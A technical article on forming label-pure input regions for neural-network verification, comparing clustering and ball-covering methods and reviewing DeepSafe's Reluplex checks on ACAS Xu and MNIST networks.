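On the ten points, the method needs three balls for A and two for B, but the balls are very large. The A ball around 34 runs from 10.5 to 57.5, because the nearest B is at 10.5. The B ball around 10.5 runs from 8 to 13. No data point lies between 10.5 and 13, but inputs there fall in both balls, so a verifier would have to require two different labels for them.

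Halving every radius solves this. Each ball's radius is then at most half the distance from its centre to the centre of any ball from another class, so the radii of two such balls can't add up to more than the distance between their centres. Five balls are still enough for the ten points, and the ball around 34 now runs from 22.25 to 45.75. In general, though, smaller balls cover fewer points each, so more balls may be needed.

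*Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2024) recommends keeping only some of the balls to avoid overfitting. This reduces coverage rather than purity, which is often better for verification because leaving an input unchecked does less harm than checking it against the wrong label. The paper also describes a variant that ranks the balls by how many points they initially contained. This puts the chosen centres closer to the middle of the data, but the argument for the 1 + ln n limit no longer applies.

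### Decision-tree boxes

A decision tree classifies data using a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, such as whether x is below 20.25. The algorithm that builds the tree evaluates every possible cut on every feature and chooses the one that gives the lowest weighted Gini index. It repeats this on each side of the cut until every group contains only one label or another stopping rule applies. Each final group occupies a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

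The ten points start with a Gini index of 0.42. The best first cut is at 20.25, halfway between 10.5 and 30, and lowers the index to 0.30. Further cuts at 1.75, 5.25 and 8.75 complete the five pure groups. The tree's result here is close to that of label-guided K-Means, but a tree can do better because the labels determine its cuts. In the earlier example, with A at 0, 5 and 10 and B at 11, label-guided K-Means needed three clusters, while a tree needs only two boxes because its first cut falls between 10 and 11.

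Trees are also built greedily, so they can miss patterns that involve two features together. If A lies at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and B at (0, 1) and (1, 0), any first cut leaves the Gini index at 0.5. An algorithm that cuts only when the index falls would stop immediately with one mixed box, although four boxes would separate the points. A tree also needs a staircase of small boxes to approximate a slanted class boundary.

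The boxes fill the space without overlapping, but much of that space contains no data. The last box in the ten-point example has no upper limit, so an input of 1,000 gets the label A. For images with 784 pixels, a box reached after ten questions limits at most ten pixels, so nearly all the images in it are noise. One remedy is to shrink each box to the smallest one that contains its data points, which is 30 to 42 in the ten-point example. Some verification methods draw such boxes around sentence embeddings or neuron activations instead of raw inputs.

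### Clustering each class separately

The simplest way to get pure clusters is to run K-Means on each class separately, which works for any number of clusters. But clustering class A this way ignores the points in class B, so some of them may lie in the middle of an A region.

In the ten-point example, using one cluster per class produces regions that contain points from the other class. The A cluster has its centre at 21.9 and an average radius of 16.2, so its region runs from 5.7 to 38.0 and contains the B points at 9.5 and 10.5. The B region runs from 4.2 to 10.8 and contains the A point at 8. Using three clusters for A and two for B would fix the problem, but we can't use purity to discover this because both original clusters already have purity 1.

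*A Boundary-Aware Non-parametric Granular-Ball Classifier Based on Minimum Description Length* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the missing step, comparing each region with the other classes, into the clustering. The algorithm starts with one ball per class and gives each ball a score, which is higher if its points are spread out or close to points of other classes. It then keeps the ball, splits it in two, or separates its core from the points nearest to other classes, whichever gives the lowest score, and repeats this for any new balls.

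One part of the cost measures how far the ball reaches past the nearest point of another class:

overlap ratio = max(0, r − δ)/r

Here r is the largest distance from the ball's centre to one of its points, and δ is the distance from the centre to the nearest point of another class. For the single A cluster, r is 21.9 and δ is 11.4, which gives a ratio of 0.48. This part adds ln(1 + ratio), which is at most 0.69, to the loss for each point in the ball, so it discourages overlap but does not forbid it. Xian and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.931 on 18 data sets, the highest of eight classifiers, but an accurate classifier can still have overlapping balls. Anyone using these balls for verification would need to check for overlaps afterwards.

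### One wrong label in a large group

Data labels are sometimes wrong, and the methods differ most in how they handle these errors. Suppose 16 points lie at the integers from 0 to 15. All have the true label A, but someone recorded the point at 7 as B. The purity of the whole group is 15/16, or about 0.94.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Label-guided K-Means | five clusters, with 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points |
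| Class cover | three balls |
| Decision tree, grown until pure | three boxes |
| Granular balls, T = 0.95 | five balls, as for label-guided K-Means |
| Granular balls, T = 0.9 | one ball |
| Supervised clustering, β = 0.1 | three clusters |
| Supervised clustering, β = 0.4 | the wrong label stays inside a larger cluster |
| Each class separately, one cluster each | 15 points in one cluster, with the wrong label as a single-point cluster inside its region |

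Label-guided K-Means does worst because it keeps halving the group that contains the mislabeled point, and it takes four splits to isolate that point. The check on the last cluster then requires the classifier to answer B at 7, so a classifier that correctly answers A would fail.

A wrong label can add more balls when the data have more features. Suppose points densely fill a disc and the one at the centre has the wrong label. No ball in the class cover may contain the centre, so a ball around a point on the rim reaches less than 60 degrees along the rim in each direction. Covering the disc therefore takes at least four balls, whereas one wrong label on a line adds only one A ball.

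A threshold of 0.9 keeps the 16 points together, but we then know that one data point in the ball contradicts the ball's label. A threshold T keeps a group with one wrong label together only if the group has at least 1/(1 − T) points, which is 10 points for T = 0.9 and 100 for T = 0.99. Splitting lowers the purity of the piece with the wrong label from 15/16 to 7/8, 3/4 and then 1/2, so a threshold of 0.95 gives the same five pieces as a threshold of 1.

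*Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification* (2026) therefore adds a minimum size, below which a ball does not split even if its purity is too low. If only balls with at least eight points may split, a threshold of 0.95 gives three balls here instead of five, and the ball containing the wrong label has purity 0.75.

The right purity threshold varies with the data. *Adaptive k Nearest Neighbors Classifier via Granular Ball Computing* (2026) states that existing methods typically need repeated tuning for different data sets and levels of label noise. *A robust three-way classifier with shadowed granular-balls based on justifiable granularity* (Yang, Xiaodiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the threshold with a weighted sum of two entropies. One rises as the data are split into more balls, and the other falls as the labels within each ball become more uniform. The method keeps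 the set of balls with the lowest sum, but the user still has to choose the weight.

None of these settings shows whether the odd label is a mistake. *GBFRS* (2025) treats a few points of another label inside a ball as a sign of label noise, which is reasonable for a classifier that should ignore errors. But the B at 7 could also be correct and belong to a small, rare class, such as an unusual road sign among common ones. Keeping the group whole would then hide the inputs that matter, and the verifier would check for the wrong label on them. The minority points in each ball are easy to list, so a person can look at them before the region goes to the verifier.

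### How the methods compare

The shape of a region affects how easily a verifier can handle it. A box is easiest because it only needs a lower and an upper limit for each feature. With L2 distance, the cell around a representative needs one linear inequality for every other representative. An L2 ball needs a quadratic constraint, which a verifier restricted to linear constraints can't handle. A box inside the ball would work, but it may be tiny. In 784 dimensions, the largest equal-sided box inside a ball of radius r extends only r/28 from the centre along each axis.

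| Family | Purity | Overlap between labels | Coverage | Number of regions | Encoding for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised clustering | traded against the number of clusters | none | whole space | falls as β rises | linear inequalities, one per rival representative |
| Granular balls | at least T within each cluster | possible, but the adaptive version splits overlapping balls | gaps between balls; some data points left out with the average radius | rises with T and with label noise | quadratic constraint for an L2 ball |
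| Class cover | no data point of another class in any ball | common at full radius, none at half | all data points, with gaps between balls | at most 1 + ln n times the minimum for each class | quadratic constraint for an L2 ball |
| Decision tree | complete if grown until pure | none | whole space, including empty parts | high if the class boundary is slanted | direct, as limits on each feature |
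| Each class separately | complete for clusters, but regions may contain other labels | common | depends on the radius | chosen by the user | quadratic constraint for an L2 ball |

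## What does a label-pure cluster guarantee about the inputs between its points?

Checking a region against its cluster's label relies on that label also being right for the unlabelled inputs between the data points. Calling a region pure can mean any of three things.

| Claim | What has the label | What it takes to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Label-pure cluster | every data point in the cluster | reading the labels |
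| Nearly pure region | nearly all the probability in the region | labelled random samples that did not shape the region |
| Label-pure region | every meaningful input in the region | an assumption about the true labels |

Probability here is measured over inputs drawn at random from some distribution. A region's impurity is the probability that an input landing in it has a different true label from the one the region requires, and a nearly pure region has an impurity close to zero.

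Methods that split until the labels agree, such as label-guided K-Means, guarantee only that the data points in each cluster share a label, not that the inputs between them do. In the toy region from 0.35 to 0.65, the cluster was label-pure even though the true label switches at 0.6. If inputs are equally likely everywhere in that region, its impurity, the share of inputs with the minority label, is 0.05/0.30, or about 17%.

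### A ball around a centroid is not the cluster's cell

K-Means cells never overlap, since each contains only the inputs closer to its centroid than to any other, but DeepSafe's balls can overlap, because a ball's radius depends only on the points in its own cluster.

For example, take four points with two features each: (0, 4) and (0, −4) with label A, and (3, 0) and (7, 0) with label B. If K-Means starts with centroids at (0, 4) and (7, 0), it separates the labels in one step and stops with centroids at (0, 0) and (5, 0). The boundary between the cells is the vertical line x = 2.5. Both A points are 4 from their centroid, so the A ball has radius 4. It crosses the boundary and contains (3, 0), which has label B. The B ball has radius 2 and also contains (3, 0), so the two balls overlap. A classifier that labels all four points correctly would fail the check on the A ball because it assigns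 label B to (3, 0).

DeepSafe shrinks each cluster's radius to the average distance of its points from the centroid. This makes no difference here, because the points in each cluster are all equally far from it. It also makes little difference when there are many features. If points fill a 784-dimensional ball evenly, their average distance from the centre is 784/785 of the full radius, so the radius shrinks by only about 0.1%.

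A safer region is the part of the ball that lies inside the cluster's own cell. With L2 distance, this restriction adds only linear inequalities to the verifier's problem, and regions with different labels no longer overlap. In the example, the restriction cuts off the A ball at 2.5 and excludes the B point. But the region's centre, (0, 0), still has no data near it, since the nearest B point is 3 away and the nearest A point is 4 away.

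### Testing a region with fresh labels

To test whether a region is nearly pure, we can draw inputs at random until m of them land in it, and ask a person to label those m. If the region's impurity is p, each has the region's label with probability 1 − p, so all m have it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ.

Suppose all m labels agree. If p were greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/m), the probability of this happening would be below 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that

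p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Because 0.05 is about e⁻³, the right-hand side is close to 3/m when m is large.

| Fresh points, all in agreement | Upper limit on impurity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 375 | 0.8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The rows for 13 and 375 match the average cluster sizes in DeepSafe's two experiments. Gopinath and colleagues clustered 60,000 MNIST images into 3,029 single-image clusters and 4,524 larger ones averaging about 13 images each. Their other data set came from ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning instructions to avoid collisions. Its 2,662,704 inputs, with five features each, formed 146 single-input clusters and 7,100 larger ones averaging about 375 inputs each. So even if we could treat a cluster's own points as fresh random samples, a typical MNIST cluster would be compatible with a wrong label for one input in five.

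This bound depends on the distribution that the points came from, so it may not hold if the classifier is used on a different mix of inputs. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If one of 59 labels disagrees, whether or not that label is mistaken, the upper limit rises from 5% to about 7.8%.

The bound also applies to one region at a time. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if we calculated one for each of 7,100 regions, we should expect up to 355 to be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, we can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/7,100, which raises the limit for a region with 375 fresh points from 0.8% to 3.1%. The same correction for the 4,524 MNIST clusters raises the limit for 13 points from 21% to 58%.

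A nearly pure region may still be unsuitable for a verifier. If inputs carrying 0.8% of a region's probability have a different true label from the rest, even a perfect classifier fails the check, because one counterexample is enough, however unlikely. Nearly pure regions are better suited to statistical testing, where an occasional wrong requirement has little effect on the estimated error rate.

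### Why the cluster's own points do not count

The calculation above is valid only if the m points could have had different labels. Label-guided K-Means splits every cluster until all its points share a label, so the m points will always have the same label, regardless of the impurity.

As an extreme example, suppose 60,000 points lie on a line and a coin flip decides the true label of every input, seen or unseen. Every region then has an impurity of about 50%. A run of at least 13 equal labels starts at any given point with probability 1/2¹³, so we expect about seven such runs among the 60,000 points. A method that searches for label-pure clusters may well pick them out. Applying the formula to a run of 13 would give an upper limit of 21%, although the real impurity is about 50%.

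The simplest remedy is to form the regions without some of the labelled points, then count how many of the held-out points in each region have that region's label. DeepSafe has no points left for this check because it clusters the test set too. Holding points back also leaves fewer to support each region. With half of the ACAS Xu data held out, a typical cluster would contain about 188 held-out points. If these fill a five-dimensional ball evenly, only about 75 lie within the average radius, which gives a limit of 3.9%.

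Another remedy is a sample-compression bound, which lets us reuse the data if a few points determine the whole region. The balls in a class cover are a good example, because two data points determine each ball's centre and radius. With n data points there are fewer than n² such balls. For any pair of points chosen in advance, the remaining points are fresh, and the formula applies to those that land in the ball. We can allow for having looked at the labels by dividing the 5% error probability among all n² possible balls:

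p ≤ 1 − (0.05/n²)^(1/m), or roughly (3 + 2 ln n)/m

Here m is the number of other points in the ball. With 60,000 points in total, the bound on impurity is roughly 25/m, about eight times the limit for fresh samples. It is 6.4% for a ball with 375 other points and 85% for a ball with 13, which is nearly useless. This version of the bound does not apply to DeepSafe's balls because their centroids and radii depend on every point in the cluster.

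### Building the partition before seeing the labels

The selection problem is easier to control if the labels have no influence on the shapes of the clusters. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, start with a tree built from unlabelled data. The top of the tree is one cluster with all the points. Each cluster below it splits into two smaller ones, down to single points. The labels then determine only how far down the tree to go:

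1. Start with the single cluster at the top.
2. Choose a cluster, preferably a large one that may still have mixed labels, and ask a person to label a random point from it.
3. Update the label counts of every cluster in the tree that contains this point.
4. If the counts suggest that smaller clusters would give fewer labelling errors, replace the cluster with those smaller ones.
5. When the budget for labels runs out, give every point the majority label of its cluster.

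The decision in step 4 still depends on the labels, so an ordinary confidence interval for the chosen cluster would be too optimistic. Dasgupta and Hsu therefore use wider intervals that hold for all clusters, all labels and all stages of the process at once. If all n labels drawn from a cluster agree, the interval has a margin of

5 · ln(1/δ′)/n

where δ′ is the permitted error probability after dividing it among all those cases. With ten possible labels, 400 labels requested one at a time and a cluster at depth six, the margin at 95% confidence is about 104/n. For a single region fixed in advance it was 3/n. They mention that intervals based directly on the binomial distribution would be more accurate.

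Their main theorem is that the method labels the data well if the tree contains a good partition. Suppose some set of clusters in the tree covers all the data, and giving each cluster its majority label would mislabel a fraction ε of the points. Then, for any η ≥ ε, the method's labelling error under their usual settings is at most 3ε + η with high probability. The number of labels it needs is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to the number of clusters in the good partition divided by η.

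On 10,000 MNIST images, the tree had a partition into 50 clusters with an error of about 12%, and the method found one using only 400 labels. The theorem guarantees only an error of at most 48% for that partition, so the method did much better than guaranteed. But at 12% error, many of the clusters must contain images of more than one digit. A verifier would need purer clusters, which means going further down the tree and using more labels.

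The method also finds rare classes quickly, because it stops requesting labels in clusters that already look pure. In a set of 43,500 space shuttle records with seven classes, the rarest class made up 0.014% of the data. Dasgupta and Hsu needed 880 labels to find at least one example of every class, whereas random sampling needed more than 8,000. Rare classes matter for purity because a region can easily contain one even when all its sampled labels agree.

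Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013), in *PLAL*, get a guarantee from an assumption about how labels vary over the input space. The assumption, which they call probabilistic Lipschitzness, limits how much of the probability lies near a change of label. For every distance λ, the probability that a random input has inputs of another class within distance λ must be at most φ(λ), where φ is a function that describes the problem. (Exceptions with zero probability don't count.)

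Suppose we partition the inputs, even without using labels, so that no two inputs in the same cell are more than λ apart. Every input in a mixed cell then has inputs of another class within λ, so the mixed cells together contain at most φ(λ) of the probability. On the toy line, with inputs equally likely from 0 to 1 and the label changing at 0.6, φ(λ) is 2λ. If we cut the line into eight equal cells, the bound is 25%. Only the cell from 0.5 to 0.625 is mixed, and it contains 12.5% of the probability. With 80 cells, the bound falls to 2.5%.

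Urner and colleagues use the assumption in a procedure that takes an unlabelled sample, asks for the labels of some points and fills in the rest. They prove that this reduces the number of labels needed for several common learning methods. For verification, the guarantee has two weaknesses. Nobody knows φ for a real problem, and the bound limits the total probability in mixed cells without identifying which cells are mixed. We would still need fresh labels from a cell before relying on it.

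### A label-pure region needs a gap between classes

No amount of sampling can establish that every meaningful input in a region has the same true label. There are unlabelled inputs between any finite set of labelled points, and one of them could have a different true label without contradicting the data.

Gopinath and colleagues therefore treat the purity of their regions as a hypothesis. But they also write that the hypothesis follows once the verifier has proved that the network gives the cluster's label throughout a region. This is a mistake, because the hypothesis is about the true labels, and the proof covers only the network's outputs. The toy classifier, for example, passed its check even though it mislabels part of the region.

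A gap between the classes is the extra assumption that would make a region label-pure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. If this holds for all meaningful inputs, then any meaningful input less than 2r from a data point must have the same true label as that point. A region is therefore label-pure if every meaningful input in it is less than 2r from some data point with the region's label. We can then say that the data points cover the region.

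In the ten-point example from the earlier sections, the wide cluster at 30, 34, 38 and 42 has a region from 32 to 40. The input at 36 is 2 away from the nearest data points, so the classes would need to be more than 2 apart for the data to cover the region. But the A at 1 and the B at 2.5 are only 1.5 apart, so 2r can be at most 1.5. With that value, the data points leave gaps at 32 to 32.5, 35.5 to 36.5 and 39.5 to 40. The region may still be label-pure, but this argument can't prove it.

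The assumption has to be limited to meaningful inputs. According to *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021), if every possible pixel pattern counts as an input and the image space is large enough, almost every image in a class is very close to an image outside it, compared with the typical distance between images.

A verifier, however, checks every input in the region, meaningful or not. If A lies at 0, B lies at 3 and the classes are exactly 3 apart, an input at 1.5 is less than 3 from both. It can't be meaningful, but balls of radius 2r, here 3, around A and B would require it to have both labels. Balls of radius r, here 1.5, avoid this conflict because they touch without overlapping. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses r-separation to limit the radius of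 its balls for this reason.

### How far apart real classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between two images with different labels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It also gives the radius that researchers typically use to test robustness on these images.

| Data set | Two training images | A test image and a training image | Typical test radius |
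|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet, photographs from a subset of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These distances correspond to 2r and are all more than twice the typical radius, so small balls of that radius around data points from different classes do not overlap.

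Later measurements mostly agree. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) also found 0.212 for CIFAR-10, using the training and test sets together. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures but found larger distances for Restricted ImageNet, 0.235 between training images and 0.271 between test and training images. The images may have been chosen or prepared differently. The paper's figures for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, can't all be right. It gives a smallest distance of 0 in L1 and L2 but 0.067 in L-infinity, and two images at distance 0 in any of these measures are identical, so the smallest distance should be 0 in all three.

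The smallest distance in a data set can overestimate the smallest distance between all meaningful inputs but never underestimate it, because adding images can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports 0.88 for 10,000 MNIST images and 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, both larger than the distances in the full training sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe the data and do not establish how the underlying distribution behaves. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

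The results also depend on cleaning the data. Yang and colleagues removed three SVHN images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. The problem is much more common in the full ImageNet, where *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found 5,836 training images with exact duplicates in the training set, most with conflicting labels. Another 797 validation images had duplicates in the training set, always under a different label. Such pairs make the distance between classes zero. ImageNet therefore seems clean enough to justify assuming a gap only after someone has removed the duplicates, although *OCCAM* (2024) concludes that standard image sets are clean enough for that assumption.

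Data other than images may need more pruning. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 data sets and calculated how many points to remove from each to get an r of at least 0.00001. Eight needed no removals, but two would have lost 21% and 32% of their points. A gap that appears only after removing nearly a third of the data is not good evidence that the true classes are separated.

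### Why the data rarely cover a region

Even with a gap between classes, covering a region takes very many points when inputs have many features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the classes are 0.2 apart in L-infinity distance. Each labelled point determines the true label throughout a box with sides of 0.4. Covering the full range takes three such boxes for one feature, nine for two, and 243 for five. For 784 features it takes 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 375 digits. Siedel and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier method that divides the whole input space into cells based on the distance between classes.

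Meaningful images occupy only a small part of this space, so covering them should take far fewer points, but we don't know how many. We can check whether the existing data are enough by looking at each test image's nearest training image. If a test image is covered, some training image of its own class is closer than the distance between classes. Every training image of another class is at least that distance away, so the nearest training image must have the right label. A test image whose nearest training image has the wrong label is therefore not covered.

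Park and colleagues measured how often a test image's nearest training image has the same label. In L-infinity distance, the labels matched for 78.92% of MNIST test images and 18.23% of CIFAR-10 test images. The training data therefore fail to cover at least 21% of the test images in MNIST and 82% in CIFAR-10. In L2 distance, the minimum uncovered shares are 3% and 65%. The real shares may be much higher, because the nearest training image can have the right label and still be too far away to determine the test image's label.

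Park and colleagues explain these results by the spread within each class. If images of the same class were always closer together than the gap between classes, a single labelled image would cover its whole class. On MNIST, the closest training images with different labels are 2.4 apart in L2 distance, but some images of the same digit are 16.2 apart. A large gap between classes is therefore enough only if the points within each class are also close together.

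A problem with few features, such as ACAS Xu, has the opposite difficulty. Millions of labelled inputs could plausibly cover much of a five-dimensional space, but there is no gap between the classes. The correct advice has to change somewhere between a situation that calls for a left turn and one that calls for a right turn. Because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which vary continuously, inputs on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. A region can be label-pure only if it contains no such change, and locating the changes requires knowledge of the problem itself.

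## How is a label-pure region checked, and what have such checks found?

DeepSafe assumes that each cluster's ball is label-pure and uses a verifier to check whether the network gives the cluster's label everywhere in it. The verifier can rule out the wrong labels one at a time.

### One query per wrong label

The network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Take a region with centroid cen, radius r and label l, and pick one wrong label l′. The verifier then looks for an input x that satisfies both of these conditions:

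‖x − cen‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

If the verifier proves that label l outscores label l′ throughout a region, the network never outputs l′ there. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. In their example, a network that reads traffic lights must never label a green light red, but labelling it yellow may be tolerable, so the query about red matters most for a region of green lights.

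If the verifier rules out every wrong label, l has the highest score throughout the region, so the network outputs l there. Proving this full robustness takes four queries with five labels and nine with ten. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a timeout on one does not affect the proofs from the others.

Each query is slightly stricter than targeted robustness requires. Suppose that at some input the region's label A scores 2.0, B scores 2.5 and C scores 3.0. This input is a counterexample for the queries about B and C, because both outscore A. But the network outputs C here, and it may never output B anywhere in the region. So a counterexample proves that the region isn't fully robust, but we have to run the network on it to see which wrong label it gets. An exact test for B would count an input as a counterexample only if B scores at least as high as every other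 label, which adds only a few linear conditions.

Gopinath and colleagues test the wrong labels in descending order of their score at the centroid. The first label tested has the score closest to l's there, so it is the most likely to outscore l somewhere in the region. Their verifier, Reluplex, usually finds a counterexample faster than it completes a proof, and one counterexample is enough to rule out full robustness. In ACAS Xu, the drone system, the lowest score marks the best advice, so the inequality and the order are both reversed.

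### Why small regions are easier

The networks in these experiments consist mostly of ReLUs, neurons that compute max(0, z). A ReLU is linear as long as its input z stays on one side of zero. Checking a region is difficult because z may be positive in one part of the region and negative in another.

For example, take a network with one input x and one ReLU, in which the wrong label's lead over the right one is

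lead = max(0, x) − 0.5x − 0.6

In the region from 0.2 to 0.8, x is always positive, so the wrong label's lead is 0.5x − 0.6. The lead is highest at 0.8, where it equals −0.2, so the wrong label always scores below the correct one. The region from −1 to 1 needs two calculations, one for negative x and one for positive x. Both give a highest lead of −0.1, which proves the same result for this region. Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

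*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier that avoids most of these cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and solves the linear part of the problem with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It then repairs any ReLU whose two variables don't match, and splits the problem into the two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable, which often determines which case applies to other ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. DeepSafe helps by giving Reluplex lower and upper limits for each feature in the region to start from.

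Katz and colleagues measured how verification time depends on the size of the region. They picked five inputs to an ACAS Xu network and used Reluplex to check L-infinity balls of different radii around each. For three of the inputs, Reluplex proved robustness at every radius they tried. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Radius | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,880 | 863 | 14,560 |
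| 0.05 | 285 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Reducing the radius to a tenth made the proofs roughly 900 to 2,400 times faster, but with five features it also made the region 100,000 times smaller. Covering the third input's largest ball with balls of radius 0.01 would take 100,000 proofs. At six seconds each, that is about a week, whereas Reluplex checked the large ball in four hours. Checking a small region is therefore more likely to finish within a time limit, but cutting a large region into equal small pieces is a slow way to verify it.

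Counterexamples are not always quick to find. For one of the other two inputs, Reluplex found a counterexample in 2 seconds at radius 0.1 but needed 1,168 seconds at radius 0.05, longer than the 656 seconds it took to prove robustness at 0.025.

### Clusters in L2, checks in L1

Gopinath and colleagues clustered the ACAS Xu data by L2 distance but checked the regions using L1 distance, because Reluplex can't handle the quadratic constraint that defines an L2 ball. It can handle piecewise-linear constraints, such as those involving absolute values.

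The L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball with the same centre and radius, because the L2 distance between two points never exceeds the L1 distance. The squared L1 distance equals the squared L2 distance plus products of absolute values, which can't be negative. The 2017 preprint has the inequality between the two distances backwards, but its conclusion that the check stays inside the cluster's ball is correct.

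Any counterexample in the L1 ball is therefore also in the L2 ball, but a proof covers only the L1 ball. With n features, the L1 ball's volume is (2r)ⁿ/n!. For five features, this is 32r⁵/120, or about 0.27r⁵. The L2 ball's volume is 8π²r⁵/15, or about 5.26r⁵, so the proof covers about 5% of the region that the cluster defined.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a proof holds only for the part they checked, but they don't say how small that part is. The checked part may contain very few of the cluster's own data points. If the points fill a five-dimensional ball evenly, about 40% of them lie within the average radius, and about 5% of those lie in the L1 ball. For an average ACAS Xu cluster of 375 points, that is about eight points.

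A larger L1 ball would fix the coverage. With n features, the L1 distance is at most √n times the L2 distance, so with five features, an L1 ball of radius √5 · r, or about 2.24r, contains the whole L2 ball. A proof for this larger ball would cover the cluster's entire region, but the ball has 2.8 times the volume of the L2 ball, so a counterexample might lie outside that region.

### What the ACAS Xu checks found

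ACAS Xu uses 45 neural networks, and Gopinath and colleagues tested one of them. The network chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

The preprint seems to give the wrong size for this network. It describes eight hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, or 2,400 in total, but Katz and colleagues describe the same 45 networks as having six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total. The mistake may come from their phrase "8 layers and 300 ReLU nodes each", which counts the input and output layers. If the preprint is wrong, the proofs apply to a network with an eighth as many ReLUs as stated.

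Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters, out of 7,100 that had more than one point.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof for all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Proof for some wrong labels, timeout for the others | 9 |
| Timeout for all four | 3 |
| Counterexample | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

The preprint's counts add up to 36 clusters, and it gives no explanation for the other four. The abstract of the 2018 conference version by Gopinath and colleagues mentions "many regions which were safe" but gives no counts.

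Full robustness for 18 of 40 clusters is a good result for a 2017 verifier, but we can't assume that the same share of all clusters would pass. The 40 were fewer than 1% of the clusters, and they were the densest, where DeepSafe's assumption of a single true label is most plausible. Checking all 7,100 one after another with the same time limit could take up to 85,200 hours, or nearly ten years, although the work is easy to spread over many computers.

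Checking each wrong label separately made the nine partial results possible, because a single query about all four labels would have timed out and proved nothing. The usefulness of a partial proof depends on which labels it rules out, since advising a turn in the wrong direction is worse than advising a weak turn when a strong one would be better.

### The experts' extra constraints

For the six clusters with counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues asked the network's developers which counterexamples would count as valid. The developers suggested looking for counterexamples that match nearby, correctly labelled inputs in three of the five features: the intruder's heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Only the distance to the intruder and its angle would then vary.

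Gopinath and colleagues ran two further checks on each of these clusters. They fixed the three features at the centroid's values in the first check, and at their most common combination of values in the cluster in the second. The slice searched in the second check doesn't pass through the centroid, so they reduced the search radius using Pythagoras' theorem. For instance, if the region has radius 5 and the slice is 3 from the centroid, the search radius is 4.

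Two of the six clusters had no counterexamples in either slice. This doesn't show that they are safe, because each slice is a two-dimensional cut through a five-dimensional region and contains none of its volume. The original counterexamples remain, although they may correspond to situations that rarely occur.

The other four clusters had counterexamples in at least one slice. The experts confirmed that these were valid but considered them borderline cases of little importance. In three of the four counterexamples plotted in the preprint, the network advises a strong turn in the opposite direction to the cluster's label. These may not be real errors, because the cluster's label may not match the true label at those exact inputs.

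### Regions that experts specify

The experts could also have specified the regions themselves. Katz and colleagues had done this for the same family of networks, using rules about when each piece of advice is appropriate. One rule was that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network should advise a strong right turn. The rule defines a region with a single correct label, and Reluplex proved in about five hours that the network they tested satisfies it.

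Other rules only exclude some of the labels, as in targeted robustness. For example, one rule says that the network should never advise a strong turn when the vertical distance between the aircraft is large. Reluplex timed out on this rule, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the size of the region and to the particular network. Under another rule, if the vertical distance is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should advise either a weak left turn or clear of conflict. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy.

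Regions like these don't depend on the density of the data, and the rule supplies the correct label. But someone has to write the rule, which is feasible for distances and angles and much harder for the pixels of a handwritten digit.

### What the MNIST checks found

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest of the 4,524 clusters with more than one image, again limiting each check to 12 hours. They used L1 distance for both the clustering and the checks, which avoided the mismatch. None of the ten regions was fully safe.

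In eight of the ten regions, Reluplex found a counterexample for every one of the nine wrong labels. In the two densest, it found one for every wrong label except the one with the lowest score at the centroid, for a total of 88 counterexamples from 90 queries. Some of these may be the same mistake, because an image for which the correct label has the lowest score is a counterexample for all nine of its region's queries. The preprint doesn't report whether Reluplex proved the remaining two queries or timed out.

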